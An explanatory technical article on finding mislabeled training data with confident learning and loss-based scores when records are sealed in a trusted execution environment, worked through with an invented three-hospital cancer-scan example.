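# Finding mislabeled training data with confident learning when no one may inspect the records

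## Wrong labels, sealed data and the missing human check

Confident learning and loss-based flagging automatically find training examples that are probably mislabeled. Both use a model trained on the data in question, compare its output for each record with the record's label, and flag the label as suspect if the two differ enough. The researchers who introduced confident learning had software drop the flagged records and train a model on the rest, with no person involved. Researchers also use flags to cut a large dataset down to a list short enough for people to check. But hospitals or banks can now use protected hardware to train a model on pooled records that nobody can view, and then nobody can check the list.

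In an invented example, three hospitals want a model that sorts scans into benign and malignant. Hospital A supplies 5,000 scans, Hospital B 3,000 and Hospital C 2,000, each with a label that a doctor recorded. Some of the labels are wrong, but nobody may open a scan to check its label. This applies to the other hospitals, the company that runs the machine and, under the project's terms, even the staff of the hospital that sent the scan.

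### A scan, a label and a probability

A labeled record is an input together with the class somebody recorded for it, such as a scan labeled "malignant". A classifier is a program that has learned from such records to assign classes to new inputs. It returns a predicted probability for each class, and these add up to 1. For this scan it might return 0.90 for benign and 0.10 for malignant. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, call the probability of the recorded label (here 0.10) the record's self-confidence, and treat a low value as a rough sign that the label is wrong.

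Cross-entropy loss is a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. For this scan, that probability is 0.10, so the loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30. If the doctor had recorded "benign", the loss would be −ln 0.90, or about 0.11. Training adjusts the model until the average loss is small, so a record whose loss stays high while most others fall may have the wrong label.

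However, a large model can memorize its training records, including the wrong labels, and may then give a plainly mistaken label a probability of 0.99. Cross-validation avoids this problem. Software splits the 10,000 scans into five parts of 2,000, trains a model on four of them and applies it to the fifth, then repeats the process with each of the other parts held out. Every scan then has an out-of-sample prediction, meaning one from a model that did not train on that scan.

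### Why a model and a label disagree

A wrong label is a recorded label that differs from the record's true class. For many datasets, someone has to define the classes before a record can have a true one. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents whose makers had never published definitions of its 16 categories, so they had to write criteria before they could count errors. By those criteria, about 10.5% of the labels were wrong, ranging from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. People also disagree about individual records. Two teams independently relabeled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photo collection. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found that they agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of the images. This is less of a problem for medical scans, because a biopsy can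 often establish what the tissue was.

A record is ambiguous if several classes fit it, or none do. The lecture notes in MIT's *Label Errors and Confident Learning* describe two kinds of ambiguity among the ImageNet labels that confident learning flagged. Some photos show more than one labeled thing, and some classes overlap by definition (a bathtub is a tub). Among the scans, a borderline lesion that pathologists disagree about would be ambiguous.

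Other records are correctly labeled but hard to classify. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows examples that confident learning flagged but human reviewers judged correctly labeled. They include a close-up of one part of an antique sewing machine and an airplane photographed from the pilot's seat, with mostly runway in view. The hospital equivalent is a malignant tumor that looks like a harmless cyst.

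A deliberate flip is a label that a contributor (a party supplying records to the shared training run) changes on purpose to affect the trained model. On any single record, it looks like an honest mistake. Deliberate flips differ from mistakes in their pattern, because a contributor can choose which labels to change. For example, Hospital C might relabel as benign only the malignant scans from one make of scanner.

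A low probability for the recorded label is compatible with all of these. Guo's experiment gives a rough idea of the mixture when no one is cheating. He ran 66 classifiers over the ImageNet validation images and collected the 1,892 that every classifier got wrong. Of those on which the relabelers had reached a decision, 61% had a wrong label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labeled objects, and 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object for which no model named a class that was actually there. Guo was studying the practice of building difficult test sets from images that models fail on, which assumes that those images are hard. He also ranked images by how little probability the classifiers gave the label, as one would to find label errors, and took the same number from the top. The two sets shared 77% of their images, and it took human relabeling to tell the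 label errors from the hard cases.

### Who can see what

Sealed data are records that software may process but no person may view. In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) describes an arrangement very like the three hospitals', in which medical providers send patient records over encrypted channels to a trusted execution environment, which trains a model on the pooled records and outputs only that model. According to the survey, organizations today mostly pool such data in ordinary clouds, under contracts and access controls. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a processor feature that shields a running program even from the operating system and the machine's administrators. If the hospitals agree in advance, the program can also release aggregate figures, such as the total number of flags.

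Before sending anything, a hospital can request an attestation, a signed report from the hardware. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains that this report typically includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the running code and a signature made with a key that the chip's manufacturer endorses. If the hash matches that of the program the hospitals agreed on, they release their records to it.

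Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, which documents a commercial service of this type, sets out who has access to what. Carried over to the hospitals, with the ban on opening scans added, it comes to this:

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital | The agreed code, the trained model, any released totals | The other hospitals' scans; its own, for this project; which scans have flags |
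| Author of the code | The code | Scans, labels, flags, the model |
| Operator of the machine | Machine settings, encrypted disk contents and traffic | Scans, labels, flags, the model |

The project's rules forbid a hospital from opening its own scans. The hardware cannot control what a hospital does with its originals, and it has other weaknesses too. According to Allen and colleagues, enclaves defend against hostile software much better than against someone with physical access to the machine, and everyone involved has to trust the manufacturer.

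Even a perfect enclave would leave the labels unverified. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the remote system launched with the approved software on genuine hardware. Google Cloud points out that a data owner can poison its own input, so "encrypted data isn't necessarily trusted data". Allen and colleagues discuss oracles, tools that can prove a piece of data came from a named source, but say explicitly that an oracle cannot show the data to be correct. For example, Hospital C could switch all 2,000 of its labels and every signature would still verify.

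### Flag first, then look

Where people may inspect the data, label cleaning usually has two stages. Software flags suspect labels, then people check them, which removes many false alarms. In the 2021 test-set study, Northcutt and colleagues ran confident learning on ten well-known datasets. For ImageNet it flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images, and five crowd workers reviewed each one. Each worker saw the image beside clear examples of the recorded class and the class the software proposed, and answered whether it showed the first, the second, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed that the recorded class was present. Across the datasets, the workers confirmed about half of the flags.

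Other fields divide the work in the same way. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework* (Al-azzawi, Barney and colleagues, 2026), a model transcribes each line of handwriting and ranks the lines by how much its transcription differs from the recorded one. A person then reads the top-ranked lines, because a correct recorded transcription of an illegible line also ends up near the top. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) turns suspected errors in object-detection data into small tasks, such as confirming that the object in a box is a real person.

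In *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019) call manual inspection of raw data essential for fixing problems and refining labels, and the hospitals can do none of it. Still, it is easy to see why they would forbid it, since Larson and Leach's audit also found sensitive personal data in 15,956 of the documents, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers.

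### Counting right and wrong flags

Suppose someone did know the truth about all 10,000 scans. Every scan would then fall into one of four cells:

| | Label wrong | Label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong, here 500 of 10,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, 400 of 600, or about 67%. Recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged, 400 of 500, or 80%, and the remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false-flag rate is the share of right labels that are flagged, 200 of 9,500, or about 2.1%. Although this rate is low, those 200 labels make up a third of the flags because right labels far outnumber wrong ones.

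Software inside the enclave can fill in only the right-hand column. It can report that the detector flagged 600 of 10,000 records, which gives an estimated noise rate of 6%. This is close to the true rate of 5%, but partly by luck, because the 200 false flags raise the total and the 100 missed errors lower it. An accurate estimate of the noise rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector flagged the right records.

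The noise rate also hides which way the errors run. A transition matrix gives, for each true class, the probability of each recorded label. Say 8,000 of the scans are truly benign and 320 of them have the label "malignant", while 180 of the 2,000 truly malignant scans have the label "benign":

| True class | Recorded as benign | Recorded as malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Malignant | 0.09 | 0.91 |

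Confident learning assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the probability of each wrong label depends only on the true class. Northcutt and colleagues defend this assumption in *Confident Learning* by noting that a leopard is more likely to be labeled "jaguar" than "bathtub". But the assumption also requires that a faint tumor be no more likely to be mislabeled than an obvious one, which is less plausible when doctors label scans.

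### What the software must decide alone

Because no one can review the flagged records, someone has to write a rule for what the agreed program does with them before seeing any results. There are four basic options.

One option is to remove the flagged records, as confident learning does, and then weight the remaining records by class so that a class with many errors doesn't lose importance in training. If the matrix above were known exactly, malignant scans would get a weight of 2,000/1,820, or about 1.10. Removing all 600 flagged scans leaves 9,400 with 100 wrong labels, so the noise rate falls from 5% to about 1.1%. It also discards 200 correctly labeled scans, which are probably not a random sample. They are likely to include tumors that look like cysts, which a cancer model especially needs to learn from.

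The software can relabel the flagged scans. With only two classes, that means switching every flagged label to the other class, which corrects 400 labels and makes 200 correct ones wrong. The pool keeps all its scans and ends with 300 wrong labels instead of 500. Switching corrects more labels than it spoils only when precision is above one half. With more classes, the software also has to pick the right replacement. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that the crowd workers rejected, a majority backed the software's proposed class for only 1,428. For the rest, the workers judged that the image showed both classes or neither, or they reached no majority.

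One option is to down-weight flagged scans, counting each as, say, a third of a scan during training. This reduces the harm from wrong labels but also makes the model learn less from correct labels that were flagged. The sensible weight depends on precision (the share of flagged labels that are actually wrong), which the hospitals don't know.

Another option is to keep the records unchanged and use the flags only for a released total. This leaves all 500 errors in place but adds no new ones.

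The cutoff for flagging must also be set in advance, and the best choice depends on whether anyone will review the flags. If a loose cutoff flags correctly labeled scans, reviewers can restore them with some extra work. In the enclave no one can do this, so each false flag removes a good scan, reduces its weight or gives it a wrong label.

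## How confident learning picks out suspect labels

Confident learning computes a cutoff for each class, so nobody has to choose the probability below which a label looks suspect. Northcutt and colleagues designed it to use two inputs, the recorded labels and the out-of-sample predicted probabilities. The hospitals can therefore use any classifier that gives each class a score. From these inputs, the software estimates how many labels are wrong and selects the records to flag.

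An example with eleven scans can show every step. Doctors labeled seven of them benign, and the cross-validated models put the probability that each was benign at 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.10. The other four were labeled malignant, and the models put the probability that each was malignant at 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20.

### Thresholds and counts

The threshold for a class is the average self-confidence of the records that carry its label:

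$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{k \in X_j} \hat p_k(j)$$

Here $X_j$ is the set of records labeled $j$, $|X_j|$ is the number of records in that set, and $\hat p_k(j)$ is the out-of-sample probability of class $j$ for record $k$. The software averages the probabilities that the model gave to label $j$ across the records with that label. The average is 5.25/7 = 0.75 for benign and 2.60/4 = 0.65 for malignant.

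Confident learning treats a scan as probably malignant if its predicted probability of malignancy is at least the average among scans labeled malignant. Northcutt and colleagues say a stricter cutoff, such as the 90th percentile, would find errors with higher confidence. They use the average because they could prove that, under certain conditions, it lets the method find all the wrong labels and no others.

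Next, the software builds the confident joint, a table that counts records by recorded label and by the class they probably belong to:

$$C_{ij} = \text{the number of records } k \in X_i \text{ for which } j = \underset{l\,:\,\hat p_k(l) \ge t_l}{\arg\max}\ \hat p_k(l)$$

For each record labeled $i$, the software lists the classes whose probability reaches that class's threshold. It picks the most probable class on the list and adds one to the cell for label $i$ and that class. If the list is empty, it doesn't count the record.

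| Recorded label | Benign probability | Malignant probability | Threshold reached | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | 0.95 | 0.05 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | 0.90 | 0.10 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | 0.85 | 0.15 | Benign | Benign |
| Benign | 0.60 | 0.40 | None | Not counted |
| Benign | 0.10 | 0.90 | Malignant | Malignant |
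| Malignant | 0.10 | 0.90 | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant | 0.20 | 0.80 | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant | 0.30 | 0.70 | Malignant | Malignant |
| Malignant | 0.80 | 0.20 | Benign | Benign |

The confident joint for the eleven scans is therefore:

| Recorded label | Probably benign | Probably malignant |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5 | 1 |
| Malignant | 1 | 3 |

The two cells containing a 1 are the off-diagonal cells, where the recorded class and the probable class differ. The scan with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 is not in the table. Northcutt and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a record that belongs to none of the classes (say, a consent form that someone uploaded as a scan) may get middling probabilities and then won't distort the counts.

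A record can also reach more than one threshold, which Northcutt and colleagues call a collision. That can't happen here, because the two thresholds add up to 1.40 and a scan's two probabilities add up to only 1. If the thresholds were 0.50 and 0.40, a scan with probabilities of 0.55 for benign and 0.45 for malignant would reach both, and the software would count it as benign, the more probable class.

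The paper gives two slightly different tie rules, which can disagree when there are three or more classes. The formula above chooses among the classes that reached their thresholds, while the pseudocode in the paper's appendix chooses the most probable class of all. Suppose the hospitals added a third class, "inflamed", and the thresholds were 0.30 for benign, 0.25 for inflamed and 0.60 for malignant. A scan labeled malignant has probabilities of 0.32 for benign, 0.27 for inflamed and 0.41 for malignant. The formula counts the scan as benign, which makes its label suspect, but the pseudocode counts it as malignant, in agreement with its label. Cleanlab, the open-source Python package the researchers published with the method, follows the pseudocode.

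Because the thresholds are averages, whether a scan looks suspect depends on the other scans in the pool. Removing the benign-labeled scan with a benign probability of 0.10 raises the benign threshold from 0.75 to about 0.86. The malignant-labeled scan with a benign probability of 0.80 then falls below the threshold and drops out of the table, even if its own probabilities stay the same. Hospital C's labels can therefore determine whether one of Hospital A's scans is flagged. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) treats confident learning separately from simpler detectors because no score computed for each record alone can reproduce this dependence.

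### From counts to an estimated noise rate

The confident joint covers only ten of the eleven scans. To estimate how many labels are wrong in the whole set, the software calibrates the table, scaling each row so that it adds up to the number of records that actually carry that label. It then divides by the total number of records, $n$:

$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} \cdot \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_{l} C_{il}} \cdot |X_i|$$

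In words, the software turns the counts in row $i$ into shares, multiplies them by the number of records labeled $i$, and expresses the result as a fraction of the dataset. The benign row has six counted scans but seven labels, so 5 becomes 5/6 × 7, or about 5.83, and 1 becomes about 1.17. The malignant row already adds up to four. Before the division by 11, the table looks like this:

| Recorded label | Estimated truly benign | Estimated truly malignant | Total |
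|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5.83 | 1.17 | 7 |
| Malignant | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| Total | 6.83 | 4.17 | 11 |

The off-diagonal cells add up to 2.17, so an estimated 2.2 of the 11 labels are wrong, a noise rate of roughly 20%. Dividing every cell by 11 gives the estimated joint distribution, with 0.530 and 0.106 in the benign row and 0.091 and 0.273 in the malignant row. Each number is the estimated probability that a random scan has that cell's recorded label and true class.

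Calibration in effect treats the uncounted scan as five-sixths benign and one-sixth malignant, the same mixture as the counted scans with its label. This assumption is questionable, because a scan goes uncounted when the model gives no class a high enough probability, and such scans may well be mislabeled more often than the counted ones. The alternative is to add up the raw off-diagonal counts, which leaves out any wrong labels among the uncounted scans. Cleanlab's documentation warns that the raw count can be too low with few classes and suggests the calibrated count for data with fewer than four, which would include the hospitals' data. The package rounds the calibrated table to whole records, so here it would report 2 errors instead of 2.17.

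The transition matrix comes from the same table. The software divides each cell by the total of its column:

$$\hat p(\text{label } i \mid \text{true class } j) = \frac{\hat Q_{ij}}{\sum_{l} \hat Q_{lj}}$$

This is the share of records estimated to belong to class $j$ that have label $i$. A truly benign scan gets the label "malignant" with an estimated probability of 1/6.83, or about 0.15. A truly malignant scan gets the label "benign" with an estimated probability of 1.17/4.17, or 0.28. If the program removes suspect scans before training, it also uses this matrix to calculate the class weights. These are 1/0.85, or about 1.17, for benign scans and 1/0.72, or about 1.39, for malignant ones.

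Eleven scans are too few for such estimates to be reliable, but larger datasets can give good ones. Northcutt and colleagues switched 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, and more than 80% of the entries in the estimated joint distribution were within 0.005 of the true values. But they switched the labels at random according to a fixed transition matrix, which is the kind of noise the method assumes. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that confident learning estimated a noise rate of 34.7% in a related collection of 100 classes, where real human mistakes had made 41.3% of the labels wrong.

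### From counts to flags

An estimate of 2.17 wrong labels doesn't settle which scans should get a flag. Northcutt and colleagues compare five rules for choosing them (to "prune" a record is to remove it from the training data):

- Plain disagreement flags every record whose most probable class differs from its label. It uses neither the thresholds nor the confident joint.
- The off-diagonal rule flags exactly the records that the confident joint counted in its off-diagonal cells.
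- Prune by class estimates the number of wrong labels in each class, $n\sum_{j \ne i} \hat Q_{ij}$, and flags that many of the records labeled $i$, starting with the lowest self-confidence.
- Prune by noise rate treats each off-diagonal cell separately. It flags the $n\hat Q_{ij}$ records labeled $i$ with the largest margin $\hat p_k(j) - \hat p_k(i)$, meaning those for which class $j$ most outscores the label.
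- The intersection flags only the records that both prune by class and prune by noise rate select.

Among the eleven scans, all five rules flag the same two: the benign-labeled scan with a benign probability of 0.10 and the malignant-labeled scan with a malignant probability of 0.20. With only two classes, prune by class and prune by noise rate always agree, apart from exact ties. Each label has only one other class it could be confused with, and the margin is 1 minus twice the self-confidence, so both rules rank the scans in the same order and flag the same number. As long as the hospitals use only these two classes, they don't need to choose between the two rules or consider their intersection.

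With the third class, inflamed, the choice does matter. Suppose the thresholds are 0.75 for benign, 0.65 for malignant and 0.60 for inflamed. The calibrated table indicates that one benign-labeled scan is really malignant and one is really inflamed. Three benign-labeled scans have low benign probabilities, and all the others are above 0.80:

| | Scan 1 | Scan 2 | Scan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
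| Malignant probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Inflamed probability | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Plain disagreement | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Off-diagonal rule | – | Flag | Flag |
| Prune by class | Flag | Flag | – |
| Prune by noise rate | – | Flag | Flag |
| Intersection | – | Flag | – |

Prune by class flags Scan 1 because its label has the lowest probability. Prune by noise rate does not flag it, because Scan 2 is a stronger candidate for malignant and Scan 3 for inflamed. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) similarly describes prune by class as finding the records in each class with the lowest model confidence, and prune by noise rate as finding those most likely to belong to a particular other class. If the agreed program removes flagged scans, flagging Scan 1 makes sense, since the model assigns its label a very low probability. Prune by noise rate is the better fit if the program relabels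 them, because each of its flags comes with a replacement class.

The off-diagonal rule and prune by noise rate agree here, but calibration can make them flag different numbers of scans. Suppose 900 scans are labeled "benign", only 600 of them reach a threshold, and 60 of those count as malignant. The off-diagonal rule flags these 60. Calibration scales the 60 up to 90 to account for all 900 scans, so prune by noise rate flags 90, at least 30 of which were never counted in the malignant column of the confident joint.

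Northcutt and colleagues also ran the rules on about a million Amazon product reviews, using the star ratings (one, three or five) as labels. Plain disagreement removed 291,000 reviews and the off-diagonal rule removed 246,000. Prune by class and prune by noise rate each removed 257,000, and their intersection removed 250,000, about 97% of what each removed alone. The overlap would probably be lower on new data, because the researchers had filled the sample with reviews that the five rules had already flagged in a larger set.

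### Why each class has its own threshold

Plain disagreement works well if the model's probabilities mean the same thing for every class, but models often favor some classes. Suppose a different model favored malignant, changing each of the eleven scans' malignant probability from $p$ to $0.8p + 0.2$. The uncounted scan's probability would rise from 0.40 to 0.52, and plain disagreement would flag it, even though the increase came only from the model's bias toward malignant.

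The benign threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.60 and the malignant threshold would rise from 0.65 to 0.72, but every scan would stay in the same cell, so the confident joint would not change. The thresholds offset the model's lean toward malignant because they come from the same model. This helps most when one class is much rarer than another, since models tend to give rare classes probabilities that are too low.

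The thresholds also leave some room for errors on single records. *Advanced Confident Learning* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, gives an example in which a record should have a probability of 0.9 for its true class and the threshold is 0.6. The model's estimate can then be up to a third too low without changing the count. But each class has only one threshold, which can't correct a bias that affects only some of its records. If the model overestimated the probability of malignancy only on scans from one make of scanner, that bias could still push those scans over the malignant threshold.

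Thresholds can also flag labels that plain disagreement would miss. If a model rarely gives malignant a high probability, the malignant threshold might be 0.40 and the benign one 0.90. A benign-labeled scan with probabilities of 0.55 for benign and 0.45 for malignant would then count as malignant, even though benign is its most probable class. Something like this may have happened in ImageNet's training images, where the confident joint counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as missiles and plain disagreement counted only 494.

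After applying any of the five rules, Cleanlab removes the flag from every record whose most probable class is its recorded label. The scan at 0.55 and 0.45 would still count toward the estimated noise rate, but it would not be flagged. Every record that the package flags under these rules therefore has a recorded label that differs from its most probable class. A program written from the paper's formulas could flag records that the package would not.

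### Choices a reviewer would tune by looking

The lecturers at MIT describe confident learning as having no hyperparameters, meaning settings that someone must choose before a run. Northcutt and colleagues make this claim only for the theory and acknowledge that cross-validation may add one, the number of folds (the parts into which it splits the data). In practice there are more choices than that, and the paper and the package don't always make the same ones:

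| Choice | Northcutt and colleagues | Cleanlab's default |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Neural networks for images, logistic regression for reviews | Logistic regression, unless the user supplies another |
| Folds | 4 for most image experiments, 5 for reviews | 5 |
| Rule for flags | Off-diagonal | Prune by noise rate |
| Flag allowed if the label is the most probable class | Yes, under the off-diagonal rule | No |

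When people may see the data, they can start with the defaults, inspect some of the flagged records and adjust. Northcutt and colleagues had people check a random sample of 500 flagged ImageNet training images, and 58% had a wrong label, several valid labels or overlapping classes. A reviewer who found that too low could try a stricter rule or a better model and draw another sample. The hospitals can't do this, so they have to choose the model, the number of folds and the rule before the run.

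The model probably matters most, because all the later steps rely on its probabilities. For the Amazon reviews, the researchers used a simple model that averages the meanings of words and short phrases. Most of its top-ranked flags looked reasonable to them, but it handled sarcasm badly. It flagged a one-star review that read "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." and proposed five stars. Anyone reading the list would notice the pattern and change the model. A scan model that worked at too low a resolution to show tiny tumors could similarly flag correctly labeled cancers, but in the enclave nobody would notice. The hospitals would have to compare candidate models beforehand, perhaps on public scans with reliable labels.

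They could also avoid cross-validation by using an existing model trained on other data, because all its predictions for the hospitals' scans would be out-of-sample. Northcutt and colleagues did this for over a million web images and found the suspect labels in three minutes on a laptop. The model must already be trained to predict the right classes, and such a model is easier to find for everyday photos than for a particular kind of scan.

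The number of folds determines how much data each cross-validated model learns from. With 10,000 scans, four folds leave 7,500 for training, five leave 8,000 and ten leave 9,000. A model trained on less data makes more mistakes, some of which become false flags. But each fold requires another full training run, and training takes nearly all the computing time. On CIFAR-10, cross-validation took the researchers about an hour, and finding the errors took less than a minute. If reviewers could inspect the records, an analyst could try both five and ten folds and see which gave the more sensible list.

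Cleanlab splits the records into folds at random, giving each fold about the same mix of recorded labels. By default it doesn't fix the seed, the number that determines how the records are shuffled, so two runs on identical data can produce different probabilities and flag different scans. The agreed program should therefore specify a seed if the hospitals want to be able to repeat the run. Cleanlab also computes each threshold from all the folds together. According to its documentation, separate thresholds for each fold would be more accurate in principle, but would rest on very few records in a small dataset (20 per fold if there are 100 records and five folds).

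To set the rule, a reviewer would normally start with a long list and shorten it until most of the flags looked right. Cleanlab has a setting that shortens the list by scaling down the estimated number of errors, so a value of 0.5 flags roughly the more suspicious half. Another setting keeps a minimum number of records in each class, so that pruning doesn't remove every record from a rare class. The default minimum is one record, which is far too low for a cancer model.

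If the hospitals had three or more classes, they might prefer the intersection, because it flags the fewest scans of all the pruning rules and nobody can restore a scan removed by mistake. The gain may be small, though. On CIFAR-10 with added errors, the intersection's precision was at most two percentage points higher than that of prune by noise rate. Whichever rule they choose, the hospitals can write the settings into the agreed program, so that the hash in the attestation covers them and nobody can quietly switch rules after seeing the released totals.

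## Flagging by training loss and other signals from the model

Confident learning usually requires training several models, but most detectors based on training loss need only one. These detectors use the model's output from early in training, before it has memorized many wrong labels.

### Right labels first, wrong labels later

*ChronoSelect* (2025) traces this approach to two findings. Researchers first showed that a neural network can memorize a whole dataset even when its labels are random. Arpit and colleagues then found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns from the correct labels first and fit the wrong labels later. The small-loss rule therefore treats a label as probably correct if its loss stays small early in training and as suspect if its loss stays high.

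In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) timed the two phases on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They gave 20% of the images a random wrong label and trained a small network for 200 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). After five epochs, the network predicted the true digit for 96% of the mislabeled images, so their recorded labels had low probabilities and high losses. By epoch 11, it predicted the assigned wrong label for 10% of these images. That share reached 50% at epoch 18, 90% at epoch 44 and 98% at the end of training.

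*On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the delay to cancellation. Each record pushes the model's output toward its own label, and with cross-entropy loss the strength of the push is 1 minus the probability the model gives that label. Of the hospitals' 2,000 truly malignant scans, 1,820 have the right label and 180 have the label "benign". If the model starts by giving each class a probability of 0.5, the right labels push toward malignant with a total strength of 910, and the wrong labels push back with 90. As the malignant probability rises, the right labels push less and the wrong labels push more, until they balance at a probability of 0.91, with about 164 on each side. To reduce the loss further, the model has to distinguish the 180 mislabeled scans from the rest by memorizing details peculiar to each one.

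A model that has reached this balance for both classes would give the following losses:

| True class | Recorded label | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Benign | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Malignant | Benign | 0.09 | 2.41 |
| Malignant | Malignant | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Benign | Malignant | 0.04 | 3.22 |

*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that in such an ideal model, wrong labels always have a higher loss than right labels of the same recorded class, provided that right labels dominate. With two classes, right labels dominate when fewer than half of the labels in each true class are wrong. A real model's probabilities will differ from the ideal ones, but the order holds if each is off by less than half the gap between the two ideal probabilities. For scans labeled benign, that limit is (0.96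 − 0.09)/2, or 0.435.

Like confident learning, the proof assumes class-conditional noise. It therefore doesn't cover a contributor who flips every malignant label from one make of scanner, leaving mostly wrong labels on those scans.

The proof also compares only records with the same recorded label. Suppose the hospitals add the class "inflamed", and doctors label inflamed scans correctly only 40% of the time but call 45% of malignant scans benign. The ideal model gives a correct "inflamed" label a probability of 0.40 and a wrong "benign" label on a malignant scan a probability of 0.45, so a single ranking of all scans would rank the correct label as more suspect than the wrong one. Gui and colleagues therefore rank records separately within each recorded class. They also average each record's loss over the epochs, because individual losses fluctuate during training.

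Networks do not always fit right labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (sums that wrap around at 113) with some of the answers wrong. In the first epochs, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and a three-layer network did the same on MNIST. Liu and Lu computed each update from all the training data at once (full-batch training), and they suggest that this can give wrong labels a larger influence per record. Most training uses small batches instead (Baygorrea and Gomes used 256 images), and the hospitals' program should too if it relies on early losses.

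### When the signal fades

Once the network has memorized a wrong label, its loss on that example is small and its prediction matches the label. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that early learning followed by memorization occurs even in simple linear models when the data have many dimensions.

In the MNIST experiment, memorization also lowered accuracy on correctly labeled test images, from a peak of 97% around epoch 6 to 86% by the end. Anyone with such a test set would have known when to stop training. But *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that larger image networks reached their best test accuracy after fitting all their training labels, including the wrong ones. A team that keeps its most accurate model may therefore keep one whose losses no longer help find mislabeled records.

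The hospitals have no verified test labels, so the agreed program could hold out some scans with their unverified labels and stop training when the model agrees with those labels most often. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva chose the number of epochs this way in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. This usually prevented heavy memorization, but on three of their datasets the models still memorized many wrong labels.

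### The main scores

Most scores pair a measure of disagreement between model and label with a rule for combining results across epochs. Some use logits, the raw class outputs that a network converts into probabilities. In the formulas below, $y$ is the recorded label, $p_t(k)$ is the probability of class $k$ in epoch $t$, $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, and $E$ is the number of epochs. A higher score means a more suspicious label.

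- Last-epoch loss is $-\ln p_E(y)$, the loss when training ends.
- Mean loss is $\frac{1}{E}\sum_t -\ln p_t(y)$, the average over all epochs.
- Logit margin is $\max_{k \ne y} z_k - z_y$, the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the label. It is positive when the model prefers another class. Software can take it from the last epoch or average it.
- Mean probability first averages each class's probability over the epochs, giving $\bar p(k)$, and then computes a loss or a margin. The margin is $\ln\big(\max_{k \ne y}\bar p(k)\,/\,\bar p(y)\big)$.

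Two scans labeled benign show why the epochs matter. One is actually malignant, and the model memorizes the wrong label in the fourth epoch. The other is benign but hard to classify.

| | Wrong label | Right label, hard scan |
|---|---|---|
| Benign probability in epochs 1 to 4 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.95 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.75, 0.85 |
| Last-epoch loss | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean loss | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| Mean logit margin | 0.37 | −0.71 |
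| Mean probability with logit margin | 0.46 | −0.62 |

The last-epoch loss wrongly ranks the correctly labeled scan as more suspect, while the other three scores get the order right. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real training runs. A model's uncertainty about an image could not reliably separate mislabeled images from hard ones, because the model stayed uncertain about both. But its predictions for mislabeled images mostly disagreed with the label throughout training, while its predictions for hard images agreed with the label some of the time.

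With three or more classes, the loss and the margin can rank records differently. If a label has a probability of 0.30, its loss is 1.20 however the model divides the rest. If the other two classes have 0.65 and 0.05, the margin is 0.77, but if they have 0.35 each, it is only 0.15. The margin is larger when one other class gets most of the remaining probability. With two classes, the loss and the margin produce the same ranking at the last epoch and for mean probability, for the same reason that prune by class and prune by noise rate agree.

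These scores rank the records but don't say how many to flag. A two-component mixture chooses the cutoff from the losses themselves. The software assumes that the losses come from two overlapping bell curves, one low and one high, and finds the curves that fit best. It then computes the probability that a given loss $\ell$ belongs to the high curve:

$$P(\text{high} \mid \ell) = \frac{w_H\, N(\ell;\mu_H,\sigma_H)}{w_L\, N(\ell;\mu_L,\sigma_L) + w_H\, N(\ell;\mu_H,\sigma_H)}$$

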